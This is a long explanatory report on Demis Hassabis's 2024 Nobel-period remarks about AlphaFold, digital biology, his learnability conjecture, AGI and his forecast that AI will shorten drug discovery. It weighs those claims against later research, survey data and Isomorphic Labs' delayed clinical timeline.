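# Demis Hassabis's 2024 Nobel remarks on AI, science and drug discovery

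## What Hassabis said, where and when

Demis Hassabis, born in London in 1976, is a British artificial intelligence (AI) researcher and the chief executive of Google DeepMind. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In the weeks around the award, he predicted that AI would open an era of "digital biology" and cut the time needed to discover new drugs from years to months or even weeks. He also expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, to follow and to carry serious risks. He has a commercial stake in the drug forecast because in 2021 he founded Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, to build on AlphaFold.

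Hassabis came to biology through games. He began playing chess at four and reached master level at 13, according to *They have revealed proteins' secrets through computing and artificial intelligence* (2024), the popular essay the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences published with the prize. He wrote video games in his teens, later turned to neuroscience, and in 2010 co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. In 2016 a DeepMind program beat a champion at the board game Go. Hassabis then looked for a scientific problem of similar difficulty.

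### Proteins and AlphaFold

Proteins do most of the chemical work in living things. Enzymes speed up reactions, antibodies fight infection, and other proteins carry signals or form muscle and feathers. A cell builds each protein by linking amino acids, which come in 20 kinds, in the order its DNA specifies. The resulting string folds into a compact shape that gives the protein its function. Biologists need to know that shape to work out how a bacterial enzyme defeats an antibiotic, or where on a protein a drug might attach.

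Researchers have mostly measured protein structures by X-ray crystallography, working out the positions of atoms from how a crystal of the protein scatters X-rays. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, the slides of his Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024) wrote that a single structure can often take years. Decades of such work had produced about 170,000 structures, which DeepMind used to train AlphaFold.

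There was good reason to think that a computer could do the job. The American chemist Christian Anfinsen found that a protein, once unfolded, always folds back into the same shape, and in 1961 he concluded that the amino acid sequence alone fixes the structure. Trying every possible shape is hopeless, however. If each of 100 amino acids can take just three positions, the chain has 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes, and a random search would outlast the age of the universe. Cyrus Levinthal pointed this out in 1969. Real proteins fold in milliseconds. (Hassabis's slides give 10^300 shapes for a typical protein; the exponent depends on the length of the chain and on how freely each link can turn.)

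Since 1994 a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction, has tested how well prediction works. Every two years the organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have just determined but kept secret, then score each predicted shape, as a percentage, on how closely it matches the measured one. Before 2018, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences wrote, the best predictions reached 40 per cent. DeepMind's first AlphaFold won that year with almost 60, but a successful prediction needed 90, and attempts to improve the program stalled. John Jumper, a recent recruit who had simulated proteins for his doctorate, then led a redesign together with Hassabis. Their AlphaFold 2 entered CASP14 in 2020. In most cases its predictions were nearly as accurate as X-ray crystallography, and the organisers declared the problem solved.

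AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure without imitating the physical process of folding. It first searches databases for similar sequences, often from other species, and lines them up. Two positions in the chain that tend to change together across species probably touch in the folded protein. If one amino acid carries an electric charge, the one it touches usually carries the opposite charge, so a mutation in one favours a matching mutation in the other. The program uses such pairs to draft a map of the distances between amino acids. Transformers, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, refine the map, and the program assembles a structure from it. After three cycles of this, it outputs a final structure with an estimate of how reliable each part is.

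DeepMind went on to predict the structures of all human proteins and then of nearly all the 200 million proteins researchers had found in Earth's organisms. It made the code public and put the predictions in a free database. By October 2024, more than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold 2. These figures measure reach, not discoveries or medicines. Hassabis described AlphaFold 2's limits to reporters in Stockholm, in footage the Associated Press published as *Demis Hassabis explains what can be expected next with his groundbreaking discoveries* (2024). He said it gives a static picture of a single protein, whereas the interesting things in biology happen when molecules interact. He described AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version that also models how proteins bind DNA, RNA and drug compounds, as a first step towards predicting those interactions.

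### The prize

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced the award on 9 October 2024. According to its press release, *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024), one half went to David Baker of the University of Washington "for computational protein design" and the other half jointly to Hassabis and Jumper "for protein structure prediction". Baker received half of the 11 million Swedish kronor (about $1.06 million), and the two DeepMind researchers received a quarter each. The chemist Johan Åqvist explained in his *Award ceremony speech* (2024) that Baker had worked on the problem in reverse, starting with a shape never seen in nature and computing a sequence that would fold into it, and that he showed by experiment in 2003 that the method worked.

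The citation for Hassabis and Jumper covers only a result that a blind contest had checked four years earlier. The Academy passed no judgement on the future of drug discovery or on AGI. In its popular essay, it says that obtaining a protein's structure once took years and now takes minutes. Hassabis forecasts a similar gain in speed for drug discovery, but that involves a much longer chain of tasks, and the prize is not evidence for his forecast.

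### The occasions and their records

Hassabis spoke twice on the day of the announcement and four more times during the Nobel week in Stockholm. The dates and places from 7 December onwards come from Nobel Prize Outreach's *Nobel Week Stockholm 2024* (2024), the official press programme.

| Date (2024) | Occasion and place | Surviving record | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October | Interview with the Nobel Prize website, by telephone | Full transcript | AI as a tool for scientists; DeepMind as a place for research; private money in science |
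| 9 October | Press conference, London | Press reports, plus a written statement from the same day | AI's potential to improve lives; AlphaFold as a "first proof point" |
| 6 December | Filmed interview with the Nobel Prize website, Stockholm | Video and a timed list of questions | Games, failure, open science, the possibilities of AI and his concerns about it |
| 7 December | Press conference, Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Stockholm | Five minutes of edited agency footage, with a machine transcript | Proteins, AlphaFold 3, faster drug discovery, AGI as his lifelong aim |
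| 8 December | Nobel lecture, Aula Magna, Stockholm University | Slides and a 29-minute video | Go, AlphaFold, AI as a method of search, digital biology, AGI |
| 9 December | *Nobel Minds* television discussion, Royal Palace, Stockholm | Broadcast and a machine transcript | Weaknesses of current AI, misuse, international cooperation, neglected diseases |
| 10 December | Award ceremony and banquet, Stockholm | Official programmes | No speech by Hassabis; David Baker the speaker for chemistry |

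The telephone interview is the best record from October, since Nobel Prize Outreach's *Demis Hassabis* (2024) gives the whole exchange. Hassabis had only just heard the news, and his claims were modest. He said that AI systems are good at finding patterns in data but cannot work out which question to ask or which hypothesis to try, and that this task stays with human scientists for the foreseeable future. He thought the best scientists might achieve more with smaller teams. Asked whether it mattered that a private company had done the work, he answered that new fields of research need a great many computers and that somebody has to pay for them.

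Only fragments of the London press conference are available. Meyer and Kahn (2024), in *Google DeepMind leaders Hassabis and Jumper win Nobel Prize for Chemistry*, reported that he proposed people would come to see AlphaFold 2 as the "first proof point" of AI's potential. The written statement in Google DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis & John Jumper awarded Nobel Prize in Chemistry* (2024) uses the same phrase, but after the words "I hope". The report may have dropped that hedge, or he may have put it more strongly aloud. The written statement is the safer source where the two differ.

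The filmed interview of 6 December covers 26 questions in about 23 minutes, most of them about Hassabis's life and his advice to young researchers. According to Nobel Prize Outreach's list of timings, he spent about a minute and a half on the greatest possibilities of AI and about a minute on his biggest concerns. The list gives the questions but not his answers, which are in the video.

The next day's press conference is hard to use as a source because the Associated Press cut its footage into separate soundbites and left out the reporters' questions. One answer begins with Hassabis calling something "a really hard question", but the footage doesn't include what he was asked. The agency's shot list also calls David Baker "John". The long answer on drug discovery, which contains Hassabis's fullest statement of the forecast during Nobel week, does seem to be uncut.

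Nobel lectures have to cover the work that won the prize, and the first 17 of Hassabis's 27 slides do so, approaching it through Go. The eighteenth turns to "implications for the bigger picture". He then discussed digital biology, Isomorphic Labs and a conjecture that classical learning algorithms can efficiently model any pattern in nature, and closed with AGI. The slides give exact wording, which matters most for the conjecture, but they are compressed, and Hassabis may have qualified a bracketed phrase when he spoke. Isomorphic Labs' *Nobel Prize lecture* (2025) has the full recording, which complements the slides.

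*Nobel Minds*, a yearly round table of laureates for Swedish Television and the BBC, was the only one of these occasions where people disagreed with Hassabis to his face. They included Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the physics prize for work on neural networks, and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The machine transcript on the note-taking site Coconote garbles several names, including Hassabis's ("Dennis Hassabis"), and does not label the speakers, so only passages where the host or another guest addresses Hassabis directly can be attributed to him with any confidence.

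Hassabis did not speak for the chemistry laureates at the banquet. One laureate from each prize gives a speech of thanks there, and Nobel Prize Outreach's press programme, dated 5 December, names David Baker for chemistry. Nobel Prize Outreach's *The Nobel Prize Banquet 2024* (2024), the programme for the evening, lists all three chemistry laureates but does not identify the speakers. The place to look for a line attributed to Hassabis's "Nobel speech" is his lecture two days earlier.

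He also spoke in public between the two Nobel dates. In an interview of 21 October, Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024), he called AI perhaps "overhyped in the near term" and still greatly underrated in the long term. On 6 November, at the Financial Times Pharma and Biotech Summit in London, he compared its likely impact to that of electricity or fire, according to the trade publication Pharmaceutical Technology. Later that month, he spoke at the AI for Science Forum, which Google DeepMind hosted with the Royal Society, according to Google's *The AI for Science Forum* (2024). His conversation there is available as a 54-minute podcast episode, Google DeepMind's *AI for Science with Sir Paul Nurse, Demis Hassabis, Jennifer Doudna* (2024). It touched on quantum computing and the surprising power of Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of an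 ordinary computer), the theme of the conjecture in his Stockholm lecture some weeks later.

### Four kinds of statement

Hassabis made some claims on these occasions more firmly than others, so a fair test of them has to account for his wording.

A year after the prize, Hassabis made a forecast that can be checked by date. In Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025), he put AGI "5 to 10 years away", which means between the end of 2030 and the end of 2035.

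On *Nobel Minds*, Hassabis argued that if it becomes cheaper to understand what proteins do, charities will be able to afford research on diseases of poor countries that large drug companies neglect. This forecast can be tested only if the cost falls, so a cost that stays high would not prove him wrong about the charities.

In his October 2024 statement, Hassabis said, "I hope we'll look back on AlphaFold as the first proof point". Because he expressed this as a hope, it commits him to very little, and he would hardly have been wrong even if it ends in disappointment.

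The lecture slide on Isomorphic Labs gives the company's goal as cutting the time that drug discovery takes from "years to months". Outsiders can measure the company's progress against this goal, but it doesn't show how likely its author thinks success is.

Hassabis often mixed forecasts with conditions and hopes. In his answer on drug discovery at the Stockholm press conference, he began the forecast with "If that all works", gave a span of five to ten years, and then added "what I hope will happen" before mentioning months or weeks. A headline that keeps only the numbers turns a conditional hope into a dated forecast. It can also mislead readers about the subject, because he gave the same five-to-ten-year span for drug discovery in December 2024 and for AGI in December 2025.

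## Digital biology and the problems AI can solve

Hassabis's forecast for drug discovery rests on a general argument in his Nobel lecture about which scientific problems AI can solve. His slides listed three features of a suitable problem. It has a massive combinatorial search space, meaning its possible solutions combine many small choices and are far too numerous to try one by one. It has a clear objective function, a number that measures how good a candidate solution is. It also has plenty of data, or an accurate and efficient simulator that can generate more. An AI system learns a model of the problem, then uses it to guide a search towards high-scoring solutions. He concluded that "many problems fit this approach".

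### How a learned model guides a search

Go fits this description almost perfectly. The game has about 10^170 possible positions, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. At Cambridge in March 2025, Hassabis explained how DeepMind's Go programs learned to handle so many positions. The first version starts with only the rules and plays some 100,000 games against itself at random. A second version trains on those games, learning to predict which moves are likely in a given position and which side will probably win. The two versions then play 100 games against each other. If the newer version wins 55 per cent of them, it replaces the older one and produces a better set of games for the next round. After 17 or 18 rounds, in a day or less, the program is stronger than the world champion. During a game, it searches only the lines of play that the network rates as promising, and it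 chooses the best one it has found when its time runs out.

Hassabis puts the number of possible shapes for a protein at 10^300. A computer that tested a billion billion (10^18) shapes every second would need 10^282 seconds to try them all, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Even with a much lower estimate of 5 × 10^47 shapes, based on a chain with 100 links and three positions per link, the same computer would need about a trillion times the age of the universe.

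A model avoids this by ruling out most of the choices in advance. Suppose it has learned enough from known proteins to settle 90 of those 100 links. The remaining ten allow 3^10, or 59,049, shapes, which a laptop could test in moments. Such a shortcut can exist only if the problem has structure. Hassabis infers that it does because real proteins fold in milliseconds, so something in the physics must guide them.

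The word "search" fits the Go programs better than AlphaFold 2, which drafts a single structure and refines it, over 192 steps by Hassabis's count, instead of listing candidate shapes and scoring each one. DeepMind trained it mainly to match structures that laboratories had already measured, rather than to minimise free energy, as Hassabis says a folding protein does. Its success therefore depended heavily on that data.

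Hassabis wants to apply the method to medicine. In the Cambridge lecture, he proposed searching through chemical compounds instead of Go positions to find a molecule that binds only to its target in the body, which would reduce side effects. However, predicting side effects in people meets his conditions much less well than playing Go or predicting protein structure does.

| Condition | Go | Protein structure | A drug's side effects in people |
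|---|---|---|---|
| Huge search space | About 10^170 positions | About 10^300 shapes | Yes: all possible drug molecules, each of which may act on thousands of proteins |
| Clear objective function | Winning the game | Closeness to the measured structure | Only in part: how much harm is acceptable depends on the disease, the dose and the patient |
| Data or simulator | The rules are a perfect simulator | About 170,000 measured structures | Weak: human data are scarce and slow to collect, and nobody can simulate a whole patient |

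Binding to the wrong protein is only one cause of side effects. The liver may turn a harmless drug into a harmful compound, or the harm may appear only after months of treatment. Rare reactions hardly show up in the data, so a model cannot learn much about them. If a drug injures one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26 per cent chance of including even one case.

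Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) offers some support for the emphasis on data. It found that the clearest scientific breakthroughs from AI so far have come mostly in fields with strong data infrastructure, such as structural biology and materials science, rather than in those with the most sophisticated mathematical models.

### Digital biology, root nodes and the virtual cell

"Digital biology" is Hassabis's name for treating living things as information-processing systems that AI can model and search. He told the Cambridge audience that such a system is "trying to resist entropy around it", that is, to keep itself in order. In his view, AI could be the right language for describing biology, as mathematics has been for physics. The comparison is imperfect because a physicist can read an equation and see why a planet moves as it does, whereas a trained network may predict a protein's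 shape very well without revealing why it takes that shape. Digital biology is best understood as a research programme whose worth depends on how many problems in biology turn out to resemble protein structure.

To choose among those problems, Hassabis looks for what he calls "root node problems". If knowledge is a tree, solving one of these opens whole new branches of research. The phrase is not on the slides for his Nobel lecture or in Nobel Prize Outreach's list of questions for the filmed interview of 6 December, and Isomorphic Labs posted the lecture video without a transcript. He used the phrase at Cambridge three months later and again in Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), an interview with a Google colleague in the journal *Daedalus*, so it is safest to credit it to these later talks. Others at the laboratory now use it too. Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking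 Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, applies it to the hardest bottlenecks in science. The term refers to how valuable a solution would be, so a root node problem may still lack the data that AI needs.

Biology lacks a simulator, so Hassabis wants to build a virtual cell, a computer model accurate enough for researchers to explore ideas on it and use the laboratory only to check the results. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, from July 2025, he said this might speed up experiments a hundredfold. His plan starts with pairs of molecules, which AlphaFold 3 covers, and moves on to a pathway, a chain of reactions such as one involved in cancer. Next would come a whole yeast cell, which is a complete organism that biologists understand well. He hopes to model the cell at the level of proteins rather than individual atoms. He also expects to need several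 linked simulations, because some processes in a cell run far faster than others.

In November 2024, Pharmaceutical Technology reported Hassabis as saying that virtual cells were "maybe ten years away", which puts them at about 2034. A useful cell model should predict how switching a gene on or off changes the activity of the cell's other genes, but early results on this part of the task were poor. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Methods*, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared five foundation models (large networks pre-trained on data from many cells) and two other deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods. For a change to two genes at once, one of the simple methods just added up the effects of changing each gene alone. None of the seven models did better than the simple methods. This suggests that large networks and existing cell data are not yet enough,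 but it doesn't refute Hassabis's plan, because he proposes building a cell up from its proteins and these models predict gene activity instead.

### The learnability conjecture

Near the end of the lecture, Hassabis moved well beyond biology and proposed that any pattern "that can be generated or found in nature can be efficiently ...". A classical algorithm runs on an ordinary computer rather than a quantum computer, which exploits the behaviour of matter at very small scales. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that Nobel lectures are traditionally "a little bit provocative" and that he had wanted to follow the tradition.

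Hassabis bases this belief on what he calls "survival of the stablest". Evolution shaped living things, weathering shaped mountains, and the planets still in orbit are those with stable orbits. Whatever survives such a process is not random, so it should have a structure that a neural network can learn. The heavy computing happens during training, after which the model answers each new question quickly.

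The slide adds that if classical systems can model certain quantum systems, this could have big implications for "complexity theory including P=NP". P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n^2 or n^3. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A large sudoku, for example, is easy to check but seems hard to solve. If P = NP, every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, and Hassabis said in the *Daedalus* interview that he does too.

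AlphaFold's success has little direct bearing on whether P = NP. That question concerns exact solutions in every case, including the worst, whereas AlphaFold gives good approximations for proteins that evolution has already selected. The connection through quantum physics is also weak. A fast classical method for simulating every quantum system would remove the main reason for building quantum computers, but it would not settle P = NP, because nobody has shown that quantum computers can quickly solve the hardest problems in NP.

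Hassabis also said in *Daedalus* that theorists don't normally consider large amounts of computing done in advance. Complexity theory does have a class for something similar, called P/poly, in which a program receives a limited amount of helpful information prepared beforehand, however long the preparation took. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow models a trained machine learning system as a probability distribution that a P/poly program can compute.

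Encrypted text is the obvious counterexample to the conjecture. A good cipher turns a message into a string that no efficient program can tell from random noise without the key. The string has a pattern, since anyone with the key can recover the message, but the cipher is designed to make that pattern hard to learn. If secure ciphers exist, some patterns are easy to generate but cannot be learned efficiently. Hassabis accepts an exception of this kind. On the podcast he said the conjecture may not hold for man-made or abstract things such as factorising large numbers, and at Cambridge he limited it to patterns with "real structure, physical structure".

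If "natural" comes to mean "whatever a network can learn", the conjecture is true by definition and predicts nothing. "Survival of the stablest" offers an independent test, because one can ask whether a selection process shaped something before trying to learn it. Hassabis has not turned this test into a precise definition, although he said in 2025 that he and colleagues were working on a possible new class of problems for natural systems.

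Fortnow has described the present similarly, but without claiming a law of nature. In *Rethinking Heuristica* (2024), he wrote that we seem to live in "Optiland", where computers solve the NP problems that come up in practice while cryptography remains secure. He distinguished this from a world where NP problems are easy on average, which would break cryptography. In a talk at Cambridge, Fortnow (2026) still named cryptography as the one major exception to AI's progress on hard problems.

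That exception may be shrinking. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) reported an August 2026 attack, developed with help from AI. Preliminary estimates put the computation it needs to find a key below the security thresholds of NIST, the US standards agency. The article raised the possibility that any mathematics with enough structure to let strangers agree on a secret in public also has enough structure for an eavesdropper to exploit. Ciphers whose users already share a secret key don't need that structure and could survive.

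Chaotic systems are a harder case for the conjecture because nature is full of them. Suppose that a small error in measuring the atmosphere doubles every two days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely then extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand. No learning algorithm can supply information that the measurements lack. Hassabis conceded on the podcast that chaotic systems "could be difficult to model", but pointed out that DeepMind's networks already forecast weather, which borders on chaos, better than traditional methods. A network can learn how weather usually develops without being able to predict the exact weather next month, so the conjecture is more plausible for typical behaviour than for exact predictions.

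The claim about quantum systems has drawn the most technical replies. Hassabis had made a similar argument at the AI for Science Forum in November 2024, and the quantum-computing researcher Rodney Van Meter responded on his blog in *Can AI "Beat" Quantum Computing?* (2024). Van Meter saw no conflict between the idea and complexity theory, and called it "a very interesting conception". He wrote that quantum computers have provable exponential advantages on some problems that need exact solutions, but that it is still unclear how many useful problems are of that kind.

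Later work partly supports both sides. *Learnable yet not simulable* (2026) describes quantum circuits whose behaviour a classical program can learn efficiently from measurements made on a quantum device. A classical program given only the circuit's description cannot compute the same behaviour in polynomial time, on the standard assumption that quantum computers are more powerful than classical ones. Data from nature can therefore replace computation. This also weakens one of Hassabis's arguments. In the University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI* (2025), he stressed that AlphaFold could approximate the structures of proteins even though they are quantum systems. But AlphaFold learned from structures that nature had already produced, so its success doesn't show that a classical computer could have derived them from quantum physics.

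*Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (2025) challenges the conjecture by proving, under an explicit but unproven assumption, that no classical circuit of manageable size can reproduce the outputs of certain quantum networks. The result holds even for circuits with any amount of advance computation built in. However, these networks are engineered, so a defender of Hassabis could count them, like ciphers, as man-made exceptions. *Comparing Classical Simulation and Sample-Based Learning of Quantum Systems* (2026) directly tested the link between how hard quantum states are to simulate and how hard they are to learn. It trained one type of neural network on quantum states while varying two properties that make them hard to simulate, and both properties affected training. Nobody has yet settled whether nature contains many patterns that are hard in this way, so the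 conjecture remains an unproven guide to research.

### More hypotheses than experiments

In his argument, Hassabis says little about the time and expense of checking an answer. A Go program gets the result of a game immediately and at almost no expense, but checking an answer in biology usually requires an experiment. If AI makes candidates easy to generate while experiments remain slow, untested ideas should pile up.

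A survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech suggests that this is happening. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

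Checking the AI's output also uses up some of the time it saves. Among those who save time, 46 per cent spend more than a quarter of it on verification. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three-quarters. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, said in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) that scientists in health and the life sciences spent the largest share of their saved time on validation. Unlike a mathematician, who can check a proof at a desk, a biologist has to make the predicted protein and test it.

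The scientists estimated these figures themselves. As Hall noted, the researchers recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and Google has an interest in the result. The finding about backlogs is therefore more credible than the one about hours saved, because it is less favorable to the product. The study did not measure the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog, so a longer backlog could mean more promising ideas or more mediocre ones. About half of the scientists also said that AI encourages them to choose safer projects, which would make them less likely to find root node problems.

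### Who asks the questions

Since the day of the prize, Hassabis has repeated his claim that people must supply the questions for the foreseeable future, and made it more specific. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that it is harder to come up with a really good conjecture than to solve one. In *Daedalus* he said that conjectures and hypotheses would come from human experts "for the next decade or so". This is in tension with his AGI forecasts, because he counts the ability to propose new conjectures as part of AGI and has given AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030.

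Learning theory gives a reason to take the claim seriously. It mostly studies whether a program that has seen some examples will do well on new ones from the same source. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that this describes a student who crams for an exam with last year's questions, but not Einstein, who made predictions about phenomena unlike anything yet observed. Hassabis sees a similar limit to his own method. He said on the podcast that a good hypothesis splits the possibilities roughly in two, so that researchers learn something whether it proves true or false, and he doubts that "a naive search on top of a model" will find one.

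AI's spectacular mathematical results of 2026 mainly show its ability to solve problems. The article on encryption, which the Foundation for American Innovation also published, lists several. Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the three-dimensional case of the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 and concerns when certain functions can be reversed. An unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In July 2025 Hassabis thought AI might "eventually" solve a problem of that rank, and it did so little more than a year later. People had posed both questions long before, so these results don't undermine his distinction between solving problems and asking questions.

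Other evidence weakens Hassabis's claim that all hypotheses must come from people. Mathematicians and physicists already use trained networks to suggest patterns, which they then state precisely and try to prove. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls this "conjecture generation" and gives examples from string theory and from DeepMind's work in pure mathematics. In July 2026, less than two years after Hassabis's remarks, his own laboratory, Google DeepMind, published *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which described agents that propose novel hypotheses as a likely next step for research. It named how to validate a "coming wave of AI-generated ideas" as the biggest question for policymakers and funders.

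*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate when they were exploring a new direction, but when working on a specific research question, they usually brought their own idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

AI can now suggest hypotheses worth testing, but it has not yet produced a question as deep as the best human ones, so Hassabis's claim holds only in that second sense. To test whether AI can reach that depth, he has proposed training a system only on what people had written by about 1900 and seeing whether it arrives at relativity, as Einstein did. Laboratories face a more ordinary form of the same problem when they have many plausible hypotheses and must decide which to test. Codreanu expects AI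 to help with that choice too, by scoring hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value, but someone must first decide how much weight to give each.

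## Drug discovery in months instead of years

Hassabis made his forecast about drug discovery three times in late 2024, hedging it differently each time. At the AI for Science Forum in November, he placed the change "in the near future". At the Stockholm press conference on 7 December, he expressed a conditional hope that would place it between the end of 2029 and the end of 2034. In his lecture the next day, he showed a slide with the phrase "years to months" but no date for the change.

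Hassabis gives his fullest answer in Stockholm. In *Demis Hassabis explains what can be expected next with his groundbreaking discoveries*, he says it takes "an average of 10 years to discover a new drug" and that this might fall to months or even weeks. He then imagines "a cure to a disease, in a matter of weeks".

Drug discovery ends when a molecule is ready for testing in people. Most molecules that get that far then fail, so discovering a drug does not mean having a cure. Hassabis's starting figure of ten years seems to include clinical trials, since it is also a common estimate for the whole process. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) gives up to 15 years and $2.6 billion for research and development together. His target of months or weeks cannot include trials, because a phase 3 trial alone takes at least a year. His tools address discovery, and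 in the same answer he called a protein's structure "only one part of the drug discovery process". The forecast makes most sense as a claim that discovery, which now takes several years, will take months.

### How long each stage takes

Drug discovery starts with a target, usually a protein that contributes to a disease. Chemists look for compounds that bind to it and then modify the best ones until they have a molecule that binds tightly, dissolves, reaches the right tissue and does little harm elsewhere. This molecule is the preclinical candidate. After further safety studies, mostly in animals, the company asks a regulator for permission to test it in people.

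Insilico Medicine (2026), an AI drug company, says a project usually takes 2.5 to 4 years to reach a preclinical candidate. The review *AI in Drug Discovery* gives 3 to 6 years from choosing a target to phase 1. The trial figures below come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as reproduced in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

| Stage | Purpose | Usual duration | Share of drugs that move on |
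|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, including safety studies | Find a molecule fit to test in people | 3 to 6 years | No comparable figure |
| Phase 1, 20 to 100 people | Check safety and find a dose | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2, up to several hundred patients | Look for signs of benefit and for side effects | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| Phase 3, 300 to 3,000 patients | Compare the drug with the alternative | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

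If the whole process takes ten years and discovery takes 4.5 of them, the middle of the range, cutting discovery to three months leaves 10 − 4.5 + 0.25 = 5.75 years, or 58 per cent of the original time. If the process takes 15 years, 10.75 years remain, or 72 per cent. The result also depends on how long discovery originally took. In a ten-year process, 43 per cent of the time would remain if discovery took six years, and 73 per cent if it took three. Hassabis's step from "months" to "weeks" makes little difference here, since cutting discovery from three months to three weeks saves only another ten weeks.

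Cancer patients would gain proportionally less from faster discovery. The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate by Sertkaya and colleagues that the three trial phases for cancer drugs take 10.8 years on average, so even instant discovery would leave more than a decade of trials.

### Isomorphic Labs' record

Isomorphic Labs' progress is the most direct test of the forecast. In 2024 the company signed research deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis, which Pharmaceutical Technology valued at $1.7 billion and $1.2 billion. Most of the money in such deals usually depends on drugs reaching agreed milestones, so the totals reflect the potential value of success more than progress so far. Hassabis said in November 2024 that the collaborations were going "extremely well", but gave no details. The company also designs its own drugs for cancer and immune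 diseases, and Fortune (2025) reported that it aims to license them to others after early trials.

In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs published results for its drug design engine, IsoDDE. AlphaFold 3 is less accurate when a protein and the compound it binds are unlike anything in its training data, which is a serious weakness in drug discovery because the most interesting targets are often new. The Runs N' Poses benchmark tests for this weakness by sorting cases by similarity to the training data. On the least similar cases, IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3. On a test set of 334 antibodies paired with the molecules they bind, IsoDDE made highly accurate predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3.

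IsoDDE also estimates how tightly a compound binds. Isomorphic Labs reported that these estimates were more accurate than those of the best physics-based methods and took a fraction of the time and cost. The engine can find binding pockets from a protein's amino acid sequence alone, and it successfully modelled some "cryptic" pockets, which are hidden until a compound binds. Good predictions of this kind let chemists make and test fewer compounds. But the benchmarks don't measure whether blocking a given protein helps a patient, and a ratio such as "twice as accurate" doesn't show how often the better system is wrong.

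Isomorphic Labs' president, Max Jaderberg, made a stronger claim about speed in a five-year review of the company. He said IsoDDE can search a space of about 10^60 possible drug molecules in days, according to 新智元's Chinese-language article *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻”* (2026). Conventional screening takes months or years to test a library of 10^5 to 10^9 compounds. If Jaderberg is right, one step in discovery already meets Hassabis's forecast. But chemists still have to make the molecules IsoDDE proposes and test them in cells and animals, and designing a drug faster does not shorten a three-month safety study.

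Investors have been enthusiastic about Isomorphic Labs. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) lists funding rounds of $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion on 17 November 2026. Two days after the last round, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a research collaboration with the drug company MSD. It had already added Johnson & Johnson to its partners. These deals show that large drug companies think the technology is worth trying, but a trial result would be stronger evidence that it works.

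Isomorphic Labs has been slower to reach patients than Hassabis said it would be. In 2025 he said it would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). At Davos on 20 January 2026, he moved the date to the end of 2026. In April, Mugglehead reported that Jaderberg had told a London audience that human studies were close but had not given a date. In May, Hassabis told Bloomberg that he "misspoke" about 2025 and had meant preclinical trials, which the company had begun (Quartz, 2026). By that account, the company did not miss a 2025 deadline for clinical trials, but he corrected himself only after a delay had been widely reported.

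In October, Isomorphic Labs still planned to file its first application to test a drug in people, and to start its first human trial, by the end of 2026. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) cited a report in The Pharma Letter, a trade publication, that several candidates were in the final studies needed for such an application. On 17 November, however, Isomorphic Labs (2026) wrote only of "positive preclinical results" that were "setting the stage for clinical entry". pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026) confirmed that the company had not yet moved any drug into trials, leaving about six weeks to meet its target.

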